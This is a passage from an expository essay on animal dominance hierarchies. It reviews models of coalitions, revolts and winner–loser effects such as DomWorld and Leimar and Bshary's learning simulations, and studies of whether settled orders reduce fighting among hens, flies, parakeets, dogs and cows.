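A revolt can succeed when b is low, but it gains its members little. As b rises, the gain grows, but the top male eventually becomes too strong to defeat. Van Schaik and colleagues therefore expect rank-changing coalitions at intermediate levels of inequality, made up of two or three males just below the top. If a coalition attacked a male several ranks above it, the males in between would lose their places too, and they could join the target to restore the old order. Where shares are fairly equal, the model allows the levelling coalitions described in *A model for leveling coalitions among primate males* (Pandit and van Schaik,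 2003). In these, males of middle and low rank combine to take a share of what a high-ranking male would otherwise get, without changing anyone's rank.

I put less weight on the prediction that steep inequality protects the top male, because the model derives strength from the shares. If an arbitrary convention had put a male of ordinary strength at the top, he could have a large share and still lose to two rivals.

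In a group of three, the two weaker animals may not want each other as allies. Ihara (2024), in *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution*, analyses three animals, two of which are fighting while the third decides whom to help. Suppose their strengths are 5, 4 and 3, the weakest is the one deciding, and a coalition fights twice as effectively as its members' summed strength. If allies split the prize equally, the weakest animal expects 40 percent of it by helping the strongest and 37 percent by helping the middle one. If allies divide the prize in proportion to strength, the figures are 30 and 32 percent, because the weakest gets a larger share with a weaker partner. This small advantage disappears if the harm from losing exceeds a quarter of the prize's value. Of Ihara's three models, only the one with proportional division predicts revolt by the weaker two.

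Ihara also collected 19 sets of observations of coalitions among male primates. In 14 of them, higher-ranking males joined forces against a lower-ranking one more often than lower-ranking males joined forces against a higher-ranking one.

Even a coalition that would win may hold back because of what would happen next. Piccione and Razin (2009), in *Coalition formation under power relations*, give an example with seven agents, numbered from most to least powerful. Their power differs so little that a larger coalition always beats a smaller one. Agents care only about their rank, which depends first on their coalition's power and then on their own.

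| Situation | Coalitions, strongest first | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | {1, 3, 5, 7}, {2, 6}, {4} | 1, 3, 5, 7, 2, 6, 4 |
| 3, 5 and 7 drop agent 1 | {3, 5, 7}, {2, 6}, {1}, {4} | 3, 5, 7, 2, 6, 1, 4 |
| 1, 2, 4 and 6 then unite | {1, 2, 4, 6}, {3, 5, 7} | 1, 2, 4, 6, 3, 5, 7 |

Agents 3, 5 and 7 would each rise one place by dropping agent 1, but the counter-coalition would then put them at the bottom. If they foresee this, they stay loyal. If agent 1 dies, the same construction puts 2, 4 and 6 in the top coalition, and 3, 5 and 7 drop below them, even though none of the survivors has become stronger or weaker.

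Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin reach a related conclusion about juntas and expect them to have three members more often than two. A junta whose members have strengths of 5, 4 and 3 shows why. Any two members could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two could then eliminate the weaker, so the weaker one has reason to refuse to take part.

Gavrilets and colleagues doubt that apes or early humans could make such calculations, and use a simple learning rule instead. In their simulations, pairs of animals come into conflict at random, and a bystander that notices may help either side. Animals that win together become more likely to help each other, opponents become less likely to, and these changes fade with time. Small increases in group size, or in the chance that bystanders notice a conflict, can abruptly shift the group from no alliances to at least one very strong one. An animal's success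 then depends mostly on its alliance and only weakly on its own fighting ability.

If the young also inherit their parents' or role models' attachments, a single alliance can absorb the whole group within several generations and leave its members with nearly equal success. This equality doesn't always last. In some runs, fights against outsiders strengthened the bonds within the dominant alliance and held it together as long as at least one outsider remained. Once everyone belonged, conflicts between members broke it up and the cycle began again. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that such a transition could explain how human hunter-gatherers became more egalitarian than other apes. They acknowledge that it is still an open empirical question whether apes and humans lie on opposite sides of the model's thresholds, as this explanation requires.

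### Why subordinates may go on yielding

The prospect of inheriting the top position can halve the length of revolt that is worth fighting. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.99, if the dominant has a 1 percent chance of dying in each round and the subordinate then gets 5 a round without a fight, the longest worthwhile revolt falls from 36 rounds to 18 at p = 0.5, and from 8 to 4 at p = 0.1. Strauss and Shizuka cite theoretical work suggesting that queuing to inherit could make subordinates more tolerant of dominants that take most of the benefits. The strategy can differ within a species. Foerster, Franz and colleagues (2016) report in *Chimpanzee females queue but males compete for social status* that female chimpanzees queue for rank while males compete for it.

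The prospect of inheriting dominance is often not enough to keep a subordinate from fighting for it. *The effect of differential survivorship on the stability of reproductive queueing* (Mesterton-Gibbons, Hardy and Field, 2006) finds that if the risk of death does not change with age, future benefits alone cannot stabilise a queue of unrelated animals unless fights for dominance can be fatal. Sufficiently close relatives can form a stable queue even if fights are never fatal, and a subordinate that already breeds a little has more reason to wait.

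In *Escalated conflict in a social hierarchy*, Cant, English and colleagues derive that serious fights are more likely when subordinates cannot breed, the group is productive, relatedness is low and subordinates are relatively strong. The first two conditions increase what a subordinate would gain by taking over, and the last improves its chances of succeeding.

The dominant can also make yielding more attractive. If it gives up 1 unit per round in the original example, yielding gives the subordinate −1 instead of −2. A subordinate whose payoff from fighting has risen to −1.5 would revolt without this concession, but has no immediate reason to once it is made. The dominant keeps 4 per round instead of falling to −2. But a subordinate that doubts the concession will last may still fight while it can, and if the concession is food, it may help the subordinate grow into a stronger rival.

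Reeve, Emlen and Keller, in *Reproductive sharing in animal societies*, contrast the idea that dominants let subordinates breed in return for peaceful cooperation with the idea that dominants cannot stop them. Clutton-Brock (1998), in *Reproductive skew, concessions and limited control*, argues that many of the patterns predicted by concession models would also appear if dominants and subordinates were merely competing to reproduce. A subordinate's share of the offspring is therefore weak evidence that the dominant allows it to breed in exchange for cooperation.

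A subordinate should also be able to demand more when it has better options outside the group. *Experimental manipulation of ecological constraints influences conflict but not cooperation* tested this by placing vacant corals near groups of damselfish. Conflict was more intense in larger corals and bigger groups, as expected, but less intense where there were many neighbouring corals.

Finally, a rebel may bear all the losses of a revolt that also benefits others. Suppose one subordinate in the six-agent order could make the top agent yield to everyone. All five subordinates would gain 7 in each later meeting with the top agent, but the rebel alone would lose 8 in each round of fighting. If the five took equal turns, each would lose an average of 1.6 per round, and at p = 0.5 a revolt of up to 115 rounds would be worthwhile, compared with 36 for a lone rebel. Yet each would do better if the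 other four did the fighting. Unless each can make its help conditional on help from the others, all five may keep yielding to an agent they could overthrow together.

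## Computer models of animals that learn whom to fight

Computer models can show how a dominance hierarchy forms among strangers. The simulated animals start without ranks, and the result of each fight changes their strength or their willingness to fight.

### Winner and loser effects

An animal that has just won a fight is often more likely to win its next one, and an animal that has just lost is often more likely to lose again. Leimar and McNamara reserve the terms "winner effect" and "loser effect" for fights against new opponents. If hen A beats hen B and B yields to her the next day, B may simply remember A. If B also yields to a stranger she would have fought before that loss, she shows a loser effect. Dehnen, Arbon and colleagues likewise treat winner–loser effects and two animals' shared history as separate influences on who wins.

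Winner and loser effects are common but not universal. Researchers have found them in insects, crustaceans, fish, birds and mammals, mostly by testing isolated pairs. Hemelrijk, Wantia and Isler (2008) point out in *Female Dominance over Males in Primates* that in a group it is hard to tell a winner effect from strength, because a strong animal will keep winning anyway. They add that recent losers often have more stress hormones and less testosterone in their blood, while the changes in winners are less clear. A loss might therefore weaken an animal, or it might only lower the animal's estimate of its own strength.

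Hermanussen, Dammhahn and colleagues (2023), in *Winner-loser effects improve social network efficiency between competitors*, simulated random contests between equal animals in which past results had no effect. The resulting relationships were random, and few sets of three animals formed a linear order. In many sets, A dominated B and B dominated C, but A and C had no relationship. Winner and loser effects can produce ranks in such a group, but how clear the ranks become depends on what the animals know. Kura, Broom and Kandler (2016), in *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation*, describe an early model by Lee Dugatkin in which animals tracked their own strength but not changes in their opponents' strength. The winner effect alone produced a linear order in groups of four. The loser effect alone produced a clear top animal and left the other three unranked.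 When Kura and colleagues gave the animals a little information about their opponents' current strength, linear orders formed.

### DomWorld

DomWorld, a model by the Dutch biologist Charlotte Hemelrijk, adds space to the winner–loser effect. Each agent has a score, DOM, which represents its fighting power. The agents follow fixed rules:

1. An agent that is far from the others moves towards them.
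2. If another agent comes within its personal space, it attacks.
3. Agent i beats agent j with probability DOM_i / (DOM_i + DOM_j).
4. The winner's score rises by StepDom × (1 − its chance of winning beforehand), and the loser's score falls by the same amount. StepDom is a constant that represents the intensity of aggression.
5. The loser flees.

The update has the same form as the Elo rating update, except that a DOM score determines the agent's chance of winning instead of estimating it.

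If A, B and C each start with a score of 16 and StepDom is 9, a win over B raises A's score to 20.5 and lowers B's to 11.5. A then has a 64 percent chance of beating B again and a 56 percent chance of beating C, which it has never met. If A does beat C, its chance against B rises to 68 percent without another fight between them. With StepDom at 1, A's first win would have raised its chance against B to only 52 percent.

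One loss can reverse an early lead. If B won the second fight, it would overtake A, 17.3 to 14.7. But if A already led 28 to 4, B would win only one fight in eight, and a single win would still leave it behind, 11.9 to 20.1.

Letting agents move around in space should make the hierarchy more stable. Agents that often lose keep fleeing and end up at the edge of the group, while the winners gather in the centre. Each agent then mostly meets others close to its own rank, so low-ranking agents get fewer chances of a lucky win over high-ranking ones.

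Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk (2022), in *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure*, compared DomWorld with records of 14 groups of four hens, collected by Brent Lindquist and Ivan Chase. They ran the model 14 times with four agents and about as many interactions per group as the hens had (518). They then repeated the runs with opponents chosen at random rather than by spatial position, and with fixed scores instead of a winner–loser effect.

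| | Full model | Without space | Without winner–loser effect | Hens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of orders without cycles | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | about 0.98 |
| Interactions that reversed the pair's last result | 3.9% | 7.8% | 8.5% | 2% |
| Interactions within a run of attacks by one agent on another | 52% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Interactions followed by a rank change | 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.4% | few |

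The match in linearity is weak evidence for the model, because van Haeringen and Hemelrijk raised StepDom until the model's hierarchy was as linear as the hens'. The results on reversals and repeated attacks are better evidence, because the researchers did not tune the model to match them. On reversals, the full model came closest to the hens. On repeated attacks, the version without a winner–loser effect was slightly closer than the full model, and the version without space was far off.

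Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk conclude that space is essential for a highly linear and stable hierarchy. Reversals doubled without space, which supports their claim about stability, but linearity was slightly higher. The version without a winner–loser effect had a linearity of 0.96, but it took its fixed scores from the end of the full model's runs, when the effect had already made the agents unequal. This result shows that large differences in strength can maintain a linear order, but not whether equals could form one without the effect.

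Lindquist and Chase had reached the opposite conclusion from the same hens. None of the winner–loser models they tested, including a version of DomWorld without space, produced hierarchies as linear as the hens'. They proposed that hens understand the hierarchy and work to keep it linear, for instance by watching others fight and inferring that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C. DomWorld's agents do none of this, so the model's success weakens the case that hens need to. However, van Haeringen and Hemelrijk acknowledge that the model's resemblance to hens cannot prove that hens use its rules.

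The model also differs from the hens in some ways. About half of the hens' reversals came in the first 60 interactions, compared with 9 percent in the model. A hen that suffered a reversal often hit back immediately, and one run of attacks lasted about 120 pecks, while the longest in the model was 17. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk suggest that the cage may explain some of this, because a beaten hen could not get away.

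A better test of a model is a prediction about data that nobody used to build it. In DomWorld, Hemelrijk and colleagues found that females ranked higher relative to males when the group contained more males. Males then fought one another more, and some lost so often that high-ranking females could beat them. They also found that female dominance increased with the share of males across 22 primate species, even after they controlled for evolutionary relatedness and the size difference between the sexes. To their surprise, the size difference had no detectable effect once they controlled for relatedness.

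The prediction held in the model only if aggression was intense, males started out stronger, and females fought much less intensely than males. Hemelrijk and colleagues could not rule out that males also let females win in return for mating.

### Learning from rewards and penalties

DomWorld's agents attack whoever comes close, and the computer draws a winner. The agents never decide to yield. In a model that Olof Leimar published in 2021, animals learn whether to attack or submit. *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) extended that model.

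The simulated animals learn whom to fight by actor-critic learning, a common form of reinforcement learning with two parts. The critic estimates how rewarding an encounter will be, and the actor holds the animal's preference for attacking. Attacking brings a perceived reward, but if both animals attack, each also receives a penalty, which tends to be larger for the weaker one. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an action if the round turns out better than the critic estimated, and less likely if it turns out worse. The critic then moves its estimate towards the actual outcome.

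Animal i's preference for attacking animal j is

l_ij = f_i θ_ii + (1 − f_i) θ_ij + γ_i ξ_ij.

- θ_ii is what i has learned about fighting in general.
- θ_ij is what i has learned about fighting j.
- f_i, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which i generalises from one opponent to others.
- ξ_ij is i's imperfect observation of its strength relative to j's, made afresh in each round.
- γ_i is how much that observation counts.

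The probability of attacking is 1 / (1 + e^(−l_ij)), so a preference of 0 means an even chance.

A winner or loser effect arises in this model without being programmed in whenever f_i is above zero, because a loss to one opponent then changes the animal's behaviour towards all of them. Suppose an animal starts with both weights at 5 and a series of defeats lowers its general weight to −15. It then meets a stranger that looks exactly as strong as itself, so the last term is zero.

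| Degree of generalisation, f | Chance of attacking the stranger |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.08 | 97% |
| 0.25 | 50% |

The starting weight and the two higher values of f are close to those that evolved in a later version of the model. The general weight of −15 is only an illustration.

The animals learn during one breeding season, but they inherit the settings of their learning mechanism, including f, γ, the learning rates and the perceived reward from attacking. Animals that reproduce more pass on their settings more often, with occasional mutations. Leimar and Bshary could therefore ask which ways of learning natural selection would favour.

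### The 2022 simulations

Leimar and Bshary simulated 2,000 groups at a time, each with eight competitors of one sex and eight animals of the other. The competitors differed in fighting ability, and each pair had up to ten contests in a season. A contest lasted several rounds and ended when one animal had attacked and the other had submitted several times in a row, or when both had repeatedly submitted. The survivors then reproduced according to rank. Leimar and Bshary let the populations evolve for 5,000 generations and repeated this at least 100 times for each set of conditions.

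Every round of fighting caused damage, which reduced an animal's fighting ability and raised its risk of dying before it could breed. Under the standard settings, 50 rounds against an equal opponent would lower an animal's ability by two standard deviations but add only a 2 percent risk of death. Each round against an opponent two standard deviations stronger would do 2.7 times as much damage to the weaker animal as a round between equals. Since damage weakens it further, its losses accelerate if it keeps fighting.

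The simulations covered twelve combinations of two conditions. The first was whether 20, 50 or 100 percent of reproduction depended on rank, with the rest divided equally. The second was how steeply the rank-dependent part favoured higher-ranked animals, from a steady decline down the ranks to everything going to the first-ranked animal.

A hierarchy formed in all twelve. The great majority of pairs settled their relationship in their first contest, and most of the fighting and damage came early in the season. The correlation between rank and fighting ability averaged 0.85–0.89. It fell to 0.75–0.80 when only the top animal gained from its rank, because the others had little reason to sort out their order. Ranks followed ability closely but not exactly, as in the assessment models described earlier, although these animals learned from rewards instead of making Bayesian calculations.

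Middle-ranking animals generally fought the most. In many conditions, though, the bottom-ranked animals suffered the most damage, because they were weaker and each round hurt them more. The dominance order reduced fighting once it was established, but the animals that gained least from it had often suffered the most damage while it formed.

The bottom-ranked animals avoided much of this damage when the rank-dependent part of reproduction went entirely to the top animal and low-ranking animals had another source of offspring. Under these conditions they gave up quickly, and some submitted to certain opponents without ever fighting them. Leimar and Bshary call this an opt-out loser effect. To measure it, they took animals from the simulated groups, let them recover from their injuries, and matched each with an inexperienced stranger of equal ability. Formerly top-ranked animals won more than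 half of these contests, while formerly low-ranked animals lost most of theirs, especially under the conditions that favoured opting out.

A strong loser effect may explain why an animal might yield to a stranger it could beat. If the animal is probably weak and has little to gain from a high rank, the effect keeps it out of fights it would usually lose. The resulting hierarchy may have clear top ranks and vague lower ones. Leimar and Bshary suspect this pattern is common in nature but say biologists need more data on low-ranking animals to test it.

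In a second paper, *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences*, Leimar and Bshary (2022) also let dominant animals interfere with the breeding of those below them. Strong interference evolved when each group produced a fixed number of offspring, because an animal could gain by taking a larger share. Almost no interference evolved when an animal's success depended only on the resources it acquired itself. When injuries also made animals worse parents in this second case, they fought about a tenth as often as animals in the first case without that penalty. Leimar and Bshary think males are often closer to the first case and females to the second, which could help explain why females in many species fight less over rank.

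### If fighting costs nothing

When Leimar and Bshary removed both the loss of condition and the risk of death, no hierarchy formed. The animals kept fighting, and their reproductive success was no longer related to their fighting ability. As in the game of Chicken, a hierarchy depends on fights being harmful enough for some to prefer yielding. Either kind of harm could limit fighting on its own. When only the risk of death remained and was made five times as high, the animals fought more overall and many more of them died. Leimar and Bshary don't show the data for the case with neither harm, and that result leaves open how little harm would be enough for a hierarchy to form.

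The model of Kura and colleagues leads to the same conclusion by another route. Its animals are equal at first, and their strength changes only through results. A win multiplies an animal's strength by 1 + V, and a lost fight multiplies it by 1 − C. An animal whose opponent retreats also gains V, while retreating costs nothing. The chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two strengths, as in DomWorld. But here each animal has its own threshold θ, and it fights only if

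its strength / its opponent's strength ≥ θ.

A threshold near 1 makes an animal retreat after one defeat, and a low threshold makes it persist. Kura and colleagues looked for the threshold that no rare alternative could beat. With V and C both at 0.1, an animal should keep fighting when it is two losses behind, where it has a 40 percent chance of winning, and give up when it is three behind, where its chance is 35 percent. If the animals are dividing a scarce resource, so that each one's share matters more than its absolute strength, they should keep fighting until they are five losses behind.

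If losing has no cost (C = 0), the best strategy is to fight to the end. If winning brings no gain (V = 0), the best strategy is to retreat at once, at least when resources are plentiful. DomWorld's agents form a dominance order even though the model's rules include no injury or risk of death, because the agents cannot refuse or prolong a fight. The requirement that fighting be costly applies to animals that choose whether to yield. In nature, selection can also change how strongly an animal perceives the reward of attacking, whereas the designers of the Chicken Coop, a reinforcement learning environment described later, set the rewards and penalties themselves.

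Kura and colleagues also conclude that animals should be less aggressive in larger groups. They compared groups of two and four under four combinations of V and C. In three, the larger group favoured a higher threshold for fighting. In the fourth, when V and C were both 0.1, the threshold for four animals fell within the range for two. In experiments on real animals, larger groups of pigs were less aggressive, but larger groups of one breed of hen were more aggressive.

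A pair's relationship cannot reverse in this model. Once an animal has retreated, its opponent grows stronger at every later meeting while its own strength stays the same, so it keeps retreating. The model can therefore show how long two animals should fight before one yields, but it cannot test whether the loser will later revolt.

Kura and colleagues assume that results change an animal's real chance of winning. They also discuss models by Sander van Doorn and colleagues in which the animals stay equally strong and base their behaviour only on the last result. These models have several possible stable outcomes. In one, earlier winners act aggressively and earlier losers yield. In another, the earlier loser becomes dominant, much like the paradoxical conventions of the Hawk-Dove game.

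### Too much generalisation

Winner and loser effects can create a dominance hierarchy. But according to Leimar and Bshary, the 2021 model showed that very strong effects slow its formation, especially in larger groups, and in extreme cases prevent it.

The preference equation suggests why. If f is 1, the term for the particular opponent disappears, and a middle-ranking animal treats all its companions alike except for what it observes about relative strength. Losing to the top animal then makes it less willing to attack the bottom one, and beating the bottom one makes it more willing to attack the top one. Larger groups have more middle-ranking animals.

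A DOM score also sums up an agent's experience with all its opponents in one number, yet DomWorld's groups of four form linear orders. The difference may be that the outcome of each fight depends on both agents' scores. An agent with a middle score will usually lose to those above it and beat those below it, even if it cannot tell its opponents apart.

### Beyond one season

Leimar and Bshary describe the hierarchies in their first paper as stable, but they tested this only in groups of eight strangers that spend one season together, with no newcomers and no animal growing stronger. The offspring scatter among other groups before the next season. They name multi-year lifespans, territories and kinship as possible extensions.

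The models also leave out coalitions, although Dehnen and colleagues list third-party support among the main influences on who wins. The model of social insects in *A simple behavioral model predicts the emergence of complex animal hierarchies* indicates that third parties could change the type of hierarchy that forms. A winner–loser interaction alone produces a linear order, but adding a policing interaction, which strips an animal of all its dominance status, produces a despotic order, in which one animal dominates the rest.

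Another difficulty is that opponents also learn. In an early analysis, Calvin Harley concluded that an evolutionarily stable learning rule must lead animals to learn the evolutionarily stable strategy. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* criticises this analysis for treating the other animals' behaviour as a fixed average, although they were learning too.

The preference equation gives a rough idea of what would happen if a subordinate did grow stronger. Suppose it has learned to yield, so that its preference for attacking the dominant is −5 and it attacks in 0.7 percent of rounds. If it then gained two standard deviations in fighting ability, its chance of attacking would rise only to between 1 and 4 percent per round, using the values of γ that evolved in the second 2022 paper. The old relationship could therefore outlast the difference in strength that produced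 it, because a subordinate that rarely attacks has few chances to learn that it would now win.

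## Animal studies of whether a settled order reduces fighting

Leimar and Bshary's simulated animals did most of their fighting early in the season, before they had settled who yielded to whom. The same pattern in real animals would fit Schjelderup-Ebbe's proposal that the order regulates conflict, but wouldn't prove it. A pair may fight less once it has settled who yields, even though the group as a whole remains violent. Disturbing an order may harm its members a great deal or hardly at all. Even if a group fights less overall, a few animals may receive most of the remaining attacks.

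### Before and after a pair settles

Animals that start as strangers and keep meeting usually settle quickly which of them is dominant, and according to Strauss and Shizuka, there is typically less aggression overall in the resulting relationship. In a pack of free-living dogs in Rome, for example, dominant dogs occasionally stole food from subordinates that did nothing in response (Silk, Cant and colleagues, 2019, *Elevated aggression is associated with uncertainty in a network of dog dominance interactions*).

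Whether aggression falls can also depend on which acts researchers count. In *Social hierarchy is established and maintained with distinct acts of aggression*, Simon and Heberlein (2020) filmed pairs of male fruit flies for 20 minutes in an arena 16 millimetres wide, with a floor made entirely of food. None of the males in the main experiment had fought before. They dated the start of dominance to when one male pursued the other until it left the floor and tried to climb the wall.

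| Act | Before dominance | After dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Fencing with the legs | frequent | sporadic |
| Boxing and tussling | peaks just before | rare, except before some reversals |
| Lunging at the opponent | rare | increasingly frequent |
| Chasing | never | begins well afterwards |

Once flies have settled, they lunge more but box and tussle less. Lunging is the most common measure of aggression in this species, while boxing and tussling are the most intense acts, so whether aggression appears to rise or fall depends on which acts a researcher counts.

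Simon and Heberlein found that dominant males did almost all the lunging but did not become dominant by lunging. When the researchers paired males from a strain that lunged a lot with males from one that lunged little, each strain won about as often as chance would predict. They conclude that lunging helps a male keep his status. In one contest in five, the two males later switched rank, and lunges clustered around these switches.

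The flies stopped their most intense fighting after they settled their ranks, but the dominant male kept attacking. Animals with more room might behave differently, since a beaten fly cannot leave a closed arena.

An order can also change whom animals attack without changing how often they attack. Hobson and DeDeo (2015), in *Social Feedback and the Emergence of Rank in Animal Society*, released two groups of monk parakeets, 21 and 19 birds, into a large outdoor pen and watched each for 24 days. Few of the birds had shared a cage before. The observers counted a win when one bird approached another and drove it from its perch. They recorded 1,013 wins in one group and 1,360 in the other.

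Hobson and DeDeo compared these records with simulations that kept each bird's dominance score and total number of attacks but otherwise assigned the attacks at random. For the first six days, the real birds' choice of targets matched the simulations. Over the next six days, birds in one group attacked those one to five ranks below them 49 percent more often than in the simulations, and birds in the other group did so 60 percent more often. The first group's rate later rose to more than twice the simulated rate. Birds in both groups also tended not to attack those far below them.

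The parakeets may have learned the order partly by watching. If A attacked B, B attacked C and C attacked D, then A attacked D less than it attacked other birds on average. Neither body size nor position in the pen reliably indicated rank. Hobson and DeDeo suggest that birds able to infer rank this way can avoid some risky encounters, which would be one way for an order to reduce harm.

The simulations had the same total number of attacks as the real groups, so comparing the two could show only a change in targets, not whether the parakeets fought less after the first week.

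### Who receives the remaining attacks

Dominant animals commonly keep attacking those below them. Hobson, Mønster and DeDeo (2018), in *Aggression heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies*, analysed records of aggression from 172 groups of 85 species. In 133 groups (77 percent), the pattern was consistent with a simple rule of attacking any lower-ranked animal, no matter how far below. In another 13 percent, animals concentrated their attacks on those just below them, as the parakeets did, and in 9 percent on those far below.

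Part of this result follows from the method. Researchers infer ranks from records of who wins, so most recorded aggression will necessarily be by higher-ranked animals against lower-ranked ones. The survey also measured how attacks were distributed, not how many there were. It is good evidence that having a rank does not spare subordinates from attack, but it does not show whether they would be attacked more in a group with no order.

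Aggression can remain among hens that already know one another. Van Dijkman, Groeneveld and colleagues (1968), in *Social order and egg production of hens*, took eight hens that had lived together for about three weeks and moved them to a new pen. The researchers assumed that the hens already had a peck order, but the hens still delivered 357 pecks in two and a half days of observation.

The first two columns below come from that experiment. The other three are rough calculations that assume each hen pecked only the hens ranked below her and divided her pecks evenly among them.

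| Rank | Pecks given | Hens below her | Pecks per hen below | Pecks received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | 7 | 16.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 72 | 6 | 12.0 | 16 |
| 3 | 39 | 5 | 7.8 | 28 |
| 4 | 45 | 4 | 11.3 | 36 |
| 5 | 58 | 3 | 19.3 | 47 |
| 6 | 9 | 2 | 4.5 | 67 |
| 7 | 19 | 1 | 19.0 | 71 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | – | 90 |

If hens follow the rule that fitted most groups in the survey, the bottom hen receives about a quarter of all pecks because every other hen can peck her. The top hen gives the most pecks, but she also has the most targets. The fifth and seventh hens pecked more per target than she did.

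Guhl (1961), in *Gonadal Hormones and Social Behavior in Infrahuman Vertebrates*, reports that a hen almost anywhere in the order may peck one particular companion at an unusually high rate. These "antipathies" may develop after a hard fight or an unsuccessful revolt, whereas a hen that submits passively at the first meeting may later receive unexpectedly few pecks. The earlier calculation of when revolt is worthwhile assumed that a beaten rebel simply went back to yielding. If the dominant hen then pecks her more than before, revolt is worthwhile in fewer cases.

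The dogs in Rome had a different distribution. Silk and colleagues used observations of 27 dogs made over 197 days in 2005 and 2006. They ranked the dogs by submissive acts, such as cringing or retreating, which they considered the clearest sign of who had won. They then simulated 1,000 networks of interactions in which rank influenced who attacked whom, and looked for pairs whose behaviour the simulations predicted poorly.

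Most of those pairs were near the middle of the order and close in rank, but not adjacent. Dogs near the middle, and dogs close to each other in rank, were involved in more aggression than their rank alone would predict. Dogs near the top also took part in more aggression, while the juveniles at the bottom started the least.

These findings count against models in which aggression simply increases with rank because high-ranking animals have more to win. They agree better with Leimar and Bshary's simulations, in which middle-ranking animals generally fought most. Silk and colleagues conclude that an order protects its middle-ranking members less than others, and that the extra aggression may be an unavoidable downside of moving up.

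The "unstable" relationships that Silk and colleagues found were those in which a dog's rank was a poor guide to its behaviour. This is closer to aggression network instability than to rank instability. They did not follow individual relationships as they reversed over time.

The researchers offer several explanations for the raised aggression among middle-ranking dogs. Dogs that are close but not adjacent in rank may be well matched yet know little about each other. If fighting ability follows a bell curve, the middle of any order will also contain more evenly matched pairs than the ends. However, most of the middle-ranking dogs in this pack were subadults, which may still have been settling their relationships. With only one pack, it is hard to separate the effect of middle rank from that of adolescence. Middle-ranking sociable weavers, a colonial African bird, also show raised aggression,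 which makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to young dogs.

High rank also has disadvantages. Strauss and Shizuka cite a study of mandrills, large African monkeys, in which more males joined groups during the mating season and males changed rank more often. During this period, high-ranking males had more oxidative damage, a form of chemical damage to cells. The changes in rank may not have caused all of this damage, because males also have more to compete for in the mating season. More generally, gaining high rank can be so demanding that an animal must hold it for some time before it benefits overall.

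### Rank and reproductive success

Despite these costs, higher-ranking females usually reproduce more successfully, according to *The effect of dominance rank on female reproductive success in social mammals* (Shivani, Huchard and Lukas, 2021), which combined 444 estimates from 187 studies of 86 species. Rank had a larger effect on how many offspring females produced than on survival, especially in species that invest heavily in reproduction. The advantage was fairly consistent across ecological conditions but depended on the social environment.

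Shivani and colleagues describe two explanations for why subordinates accept their position. Challenging a dominant or leaving the group may be worse for them, or both sides may gain because a hierarchy spares them from open fighting. The meta-analysis does not show which explanation is right, because under either one a low-ranking female would have fewer offspring than a high-ranking one. To find out whether the hierarchy benefits her, we would need to know how she would do in a group without one. In the earlier six-agent example, the lowest agent did worse than it would have with no order.

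A correlation between rank and reproduction also does not show whether one causes the other. A healthy hen might both win more fights and lay more eggs, even if her rank had no effect on her laying. To separate the effects of rank and health, Van Dijkman and colleagues built up a flock of 48 hens by adding eight arbitrarily chosen hens at a time, about a week apart. Hens that arrived earlier tended to rank higher. Since health had not determined the order of arrival, it should have had less influence on rank than usual.

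Higher-ranking hens in this flock still laid more eggs, which van Dijkman and colleagues attribute to their better access to food. This is stronger evidence that rank affects laying than an ordinary correlation would be, but it is not conclusive, because the earlier hens also had longer to get used to the pen and hens still differed in rank within each batch.

James and Foenander (1961), in *Social behaviour studies on domestic animals. I. Hens in laying cages*, determined the ranks of neighbouring hens by testing them in pairs. Low rank delayed sexual maturity and so reduced early egg production, but it did not seem to affect how intensively the hens laid afterwards. The effect apparently arose only when the birds first entered the cages. If so, a lasting order spares hens from another such setback.

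Comparing animals at a single moment can also exaggerate how much subordinates lose over a lifetime. Strauss and Shizuka point out that if all animals start low and rise with age, a subordinate may appear to be losing out even though it will later reach the top. Lifetime success could then be fairly equal, even though rank matters a great deal in any given year. An animal that stays at the bottom all its life still loses out.

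### Disturbed groups

In a classic experiment published in 1944, A. M. Guhl and W. C. Allee compared organised flocks of hens with birds whose social order they kept changing. Guhl later wrote that they did this by regularly moving hens from isolation into a flock, or from one flock to another. *Breed Differences Among Chickens as Related to Compatibility When Reared Together* (Bellah, 1957) summarises the results without giving figures. Hens in the organised flocks were less aggressive, ate more, gained more weight and laid more eggs.

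The hens that were repeatedly moved ate less and laid fewer eggs, as the conflict-reduction hypothesis predicts. But besides disturbing their ranks, the moves surrounded them with strangers and repeatedly made them newcomers, whom residents tend to attack. A fairer comparison would move hens just as often but always return them to companions they knew. If those hens also ate less and laid fewer eggs, the moves themselves would be at least partly responsible.

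In Van Dijkman and colleagues' flock, pecking and rank depended heavily on which birds were newcomers. On the first day after each of the first three additions, observers saw residents peck newcomers, but saw no pecking among residents and none by newcomers. Over all five additions, 32 of the 40 newcomers ended up in the bottom half of the order, compared with the 20 expected by chance. The order among the residents hardly changed.

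Membership instability caused conflict here, with very little rank instability among the animals already present. The newcomers suffered most of the harm. An experimenter who measured only the flock's total pecks after adding birds could mistake hostility to strangers for a breakdown of the old order.

Disturbance can also affect animals that stay where they are. Arave and Albright (1976), in *Social rank and physiological traits of dairy cows*, exchanged cows between groups and found that the persistency of milk yield, a measure of how well cows keep up their production, fell by an average of 5 percent from one week to the next. The fall affected both cows that had moved and cows that had not, so being moved is unlikely to explain all of it. However, the cause may not have been social disturbance, because something else could have changed for both sets of cows that week.

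These results support the claim that frequent changes of companions are bad for domestic animals. They are weaker evidence that losing a dominance order causes the harm, because in each case the animals also had to live with unfamiliar companions.

### The missing comparison

The most direct test would compare groups that have a hierarchy with similar groups that have none, but researchers rarely find the second kind. Guhl mentions a 1934 report that howler monkeys had virtually no dominance order. Comparing them with a strongly hierarchical monkey species would tell us little, since the two species would also differ in diet, group size and much else. Simon and Heberlein had six pairs of flies that did not settle within 20 minutes, but they left these out of their main analysis, and six pairs would be too few to show much anyway.

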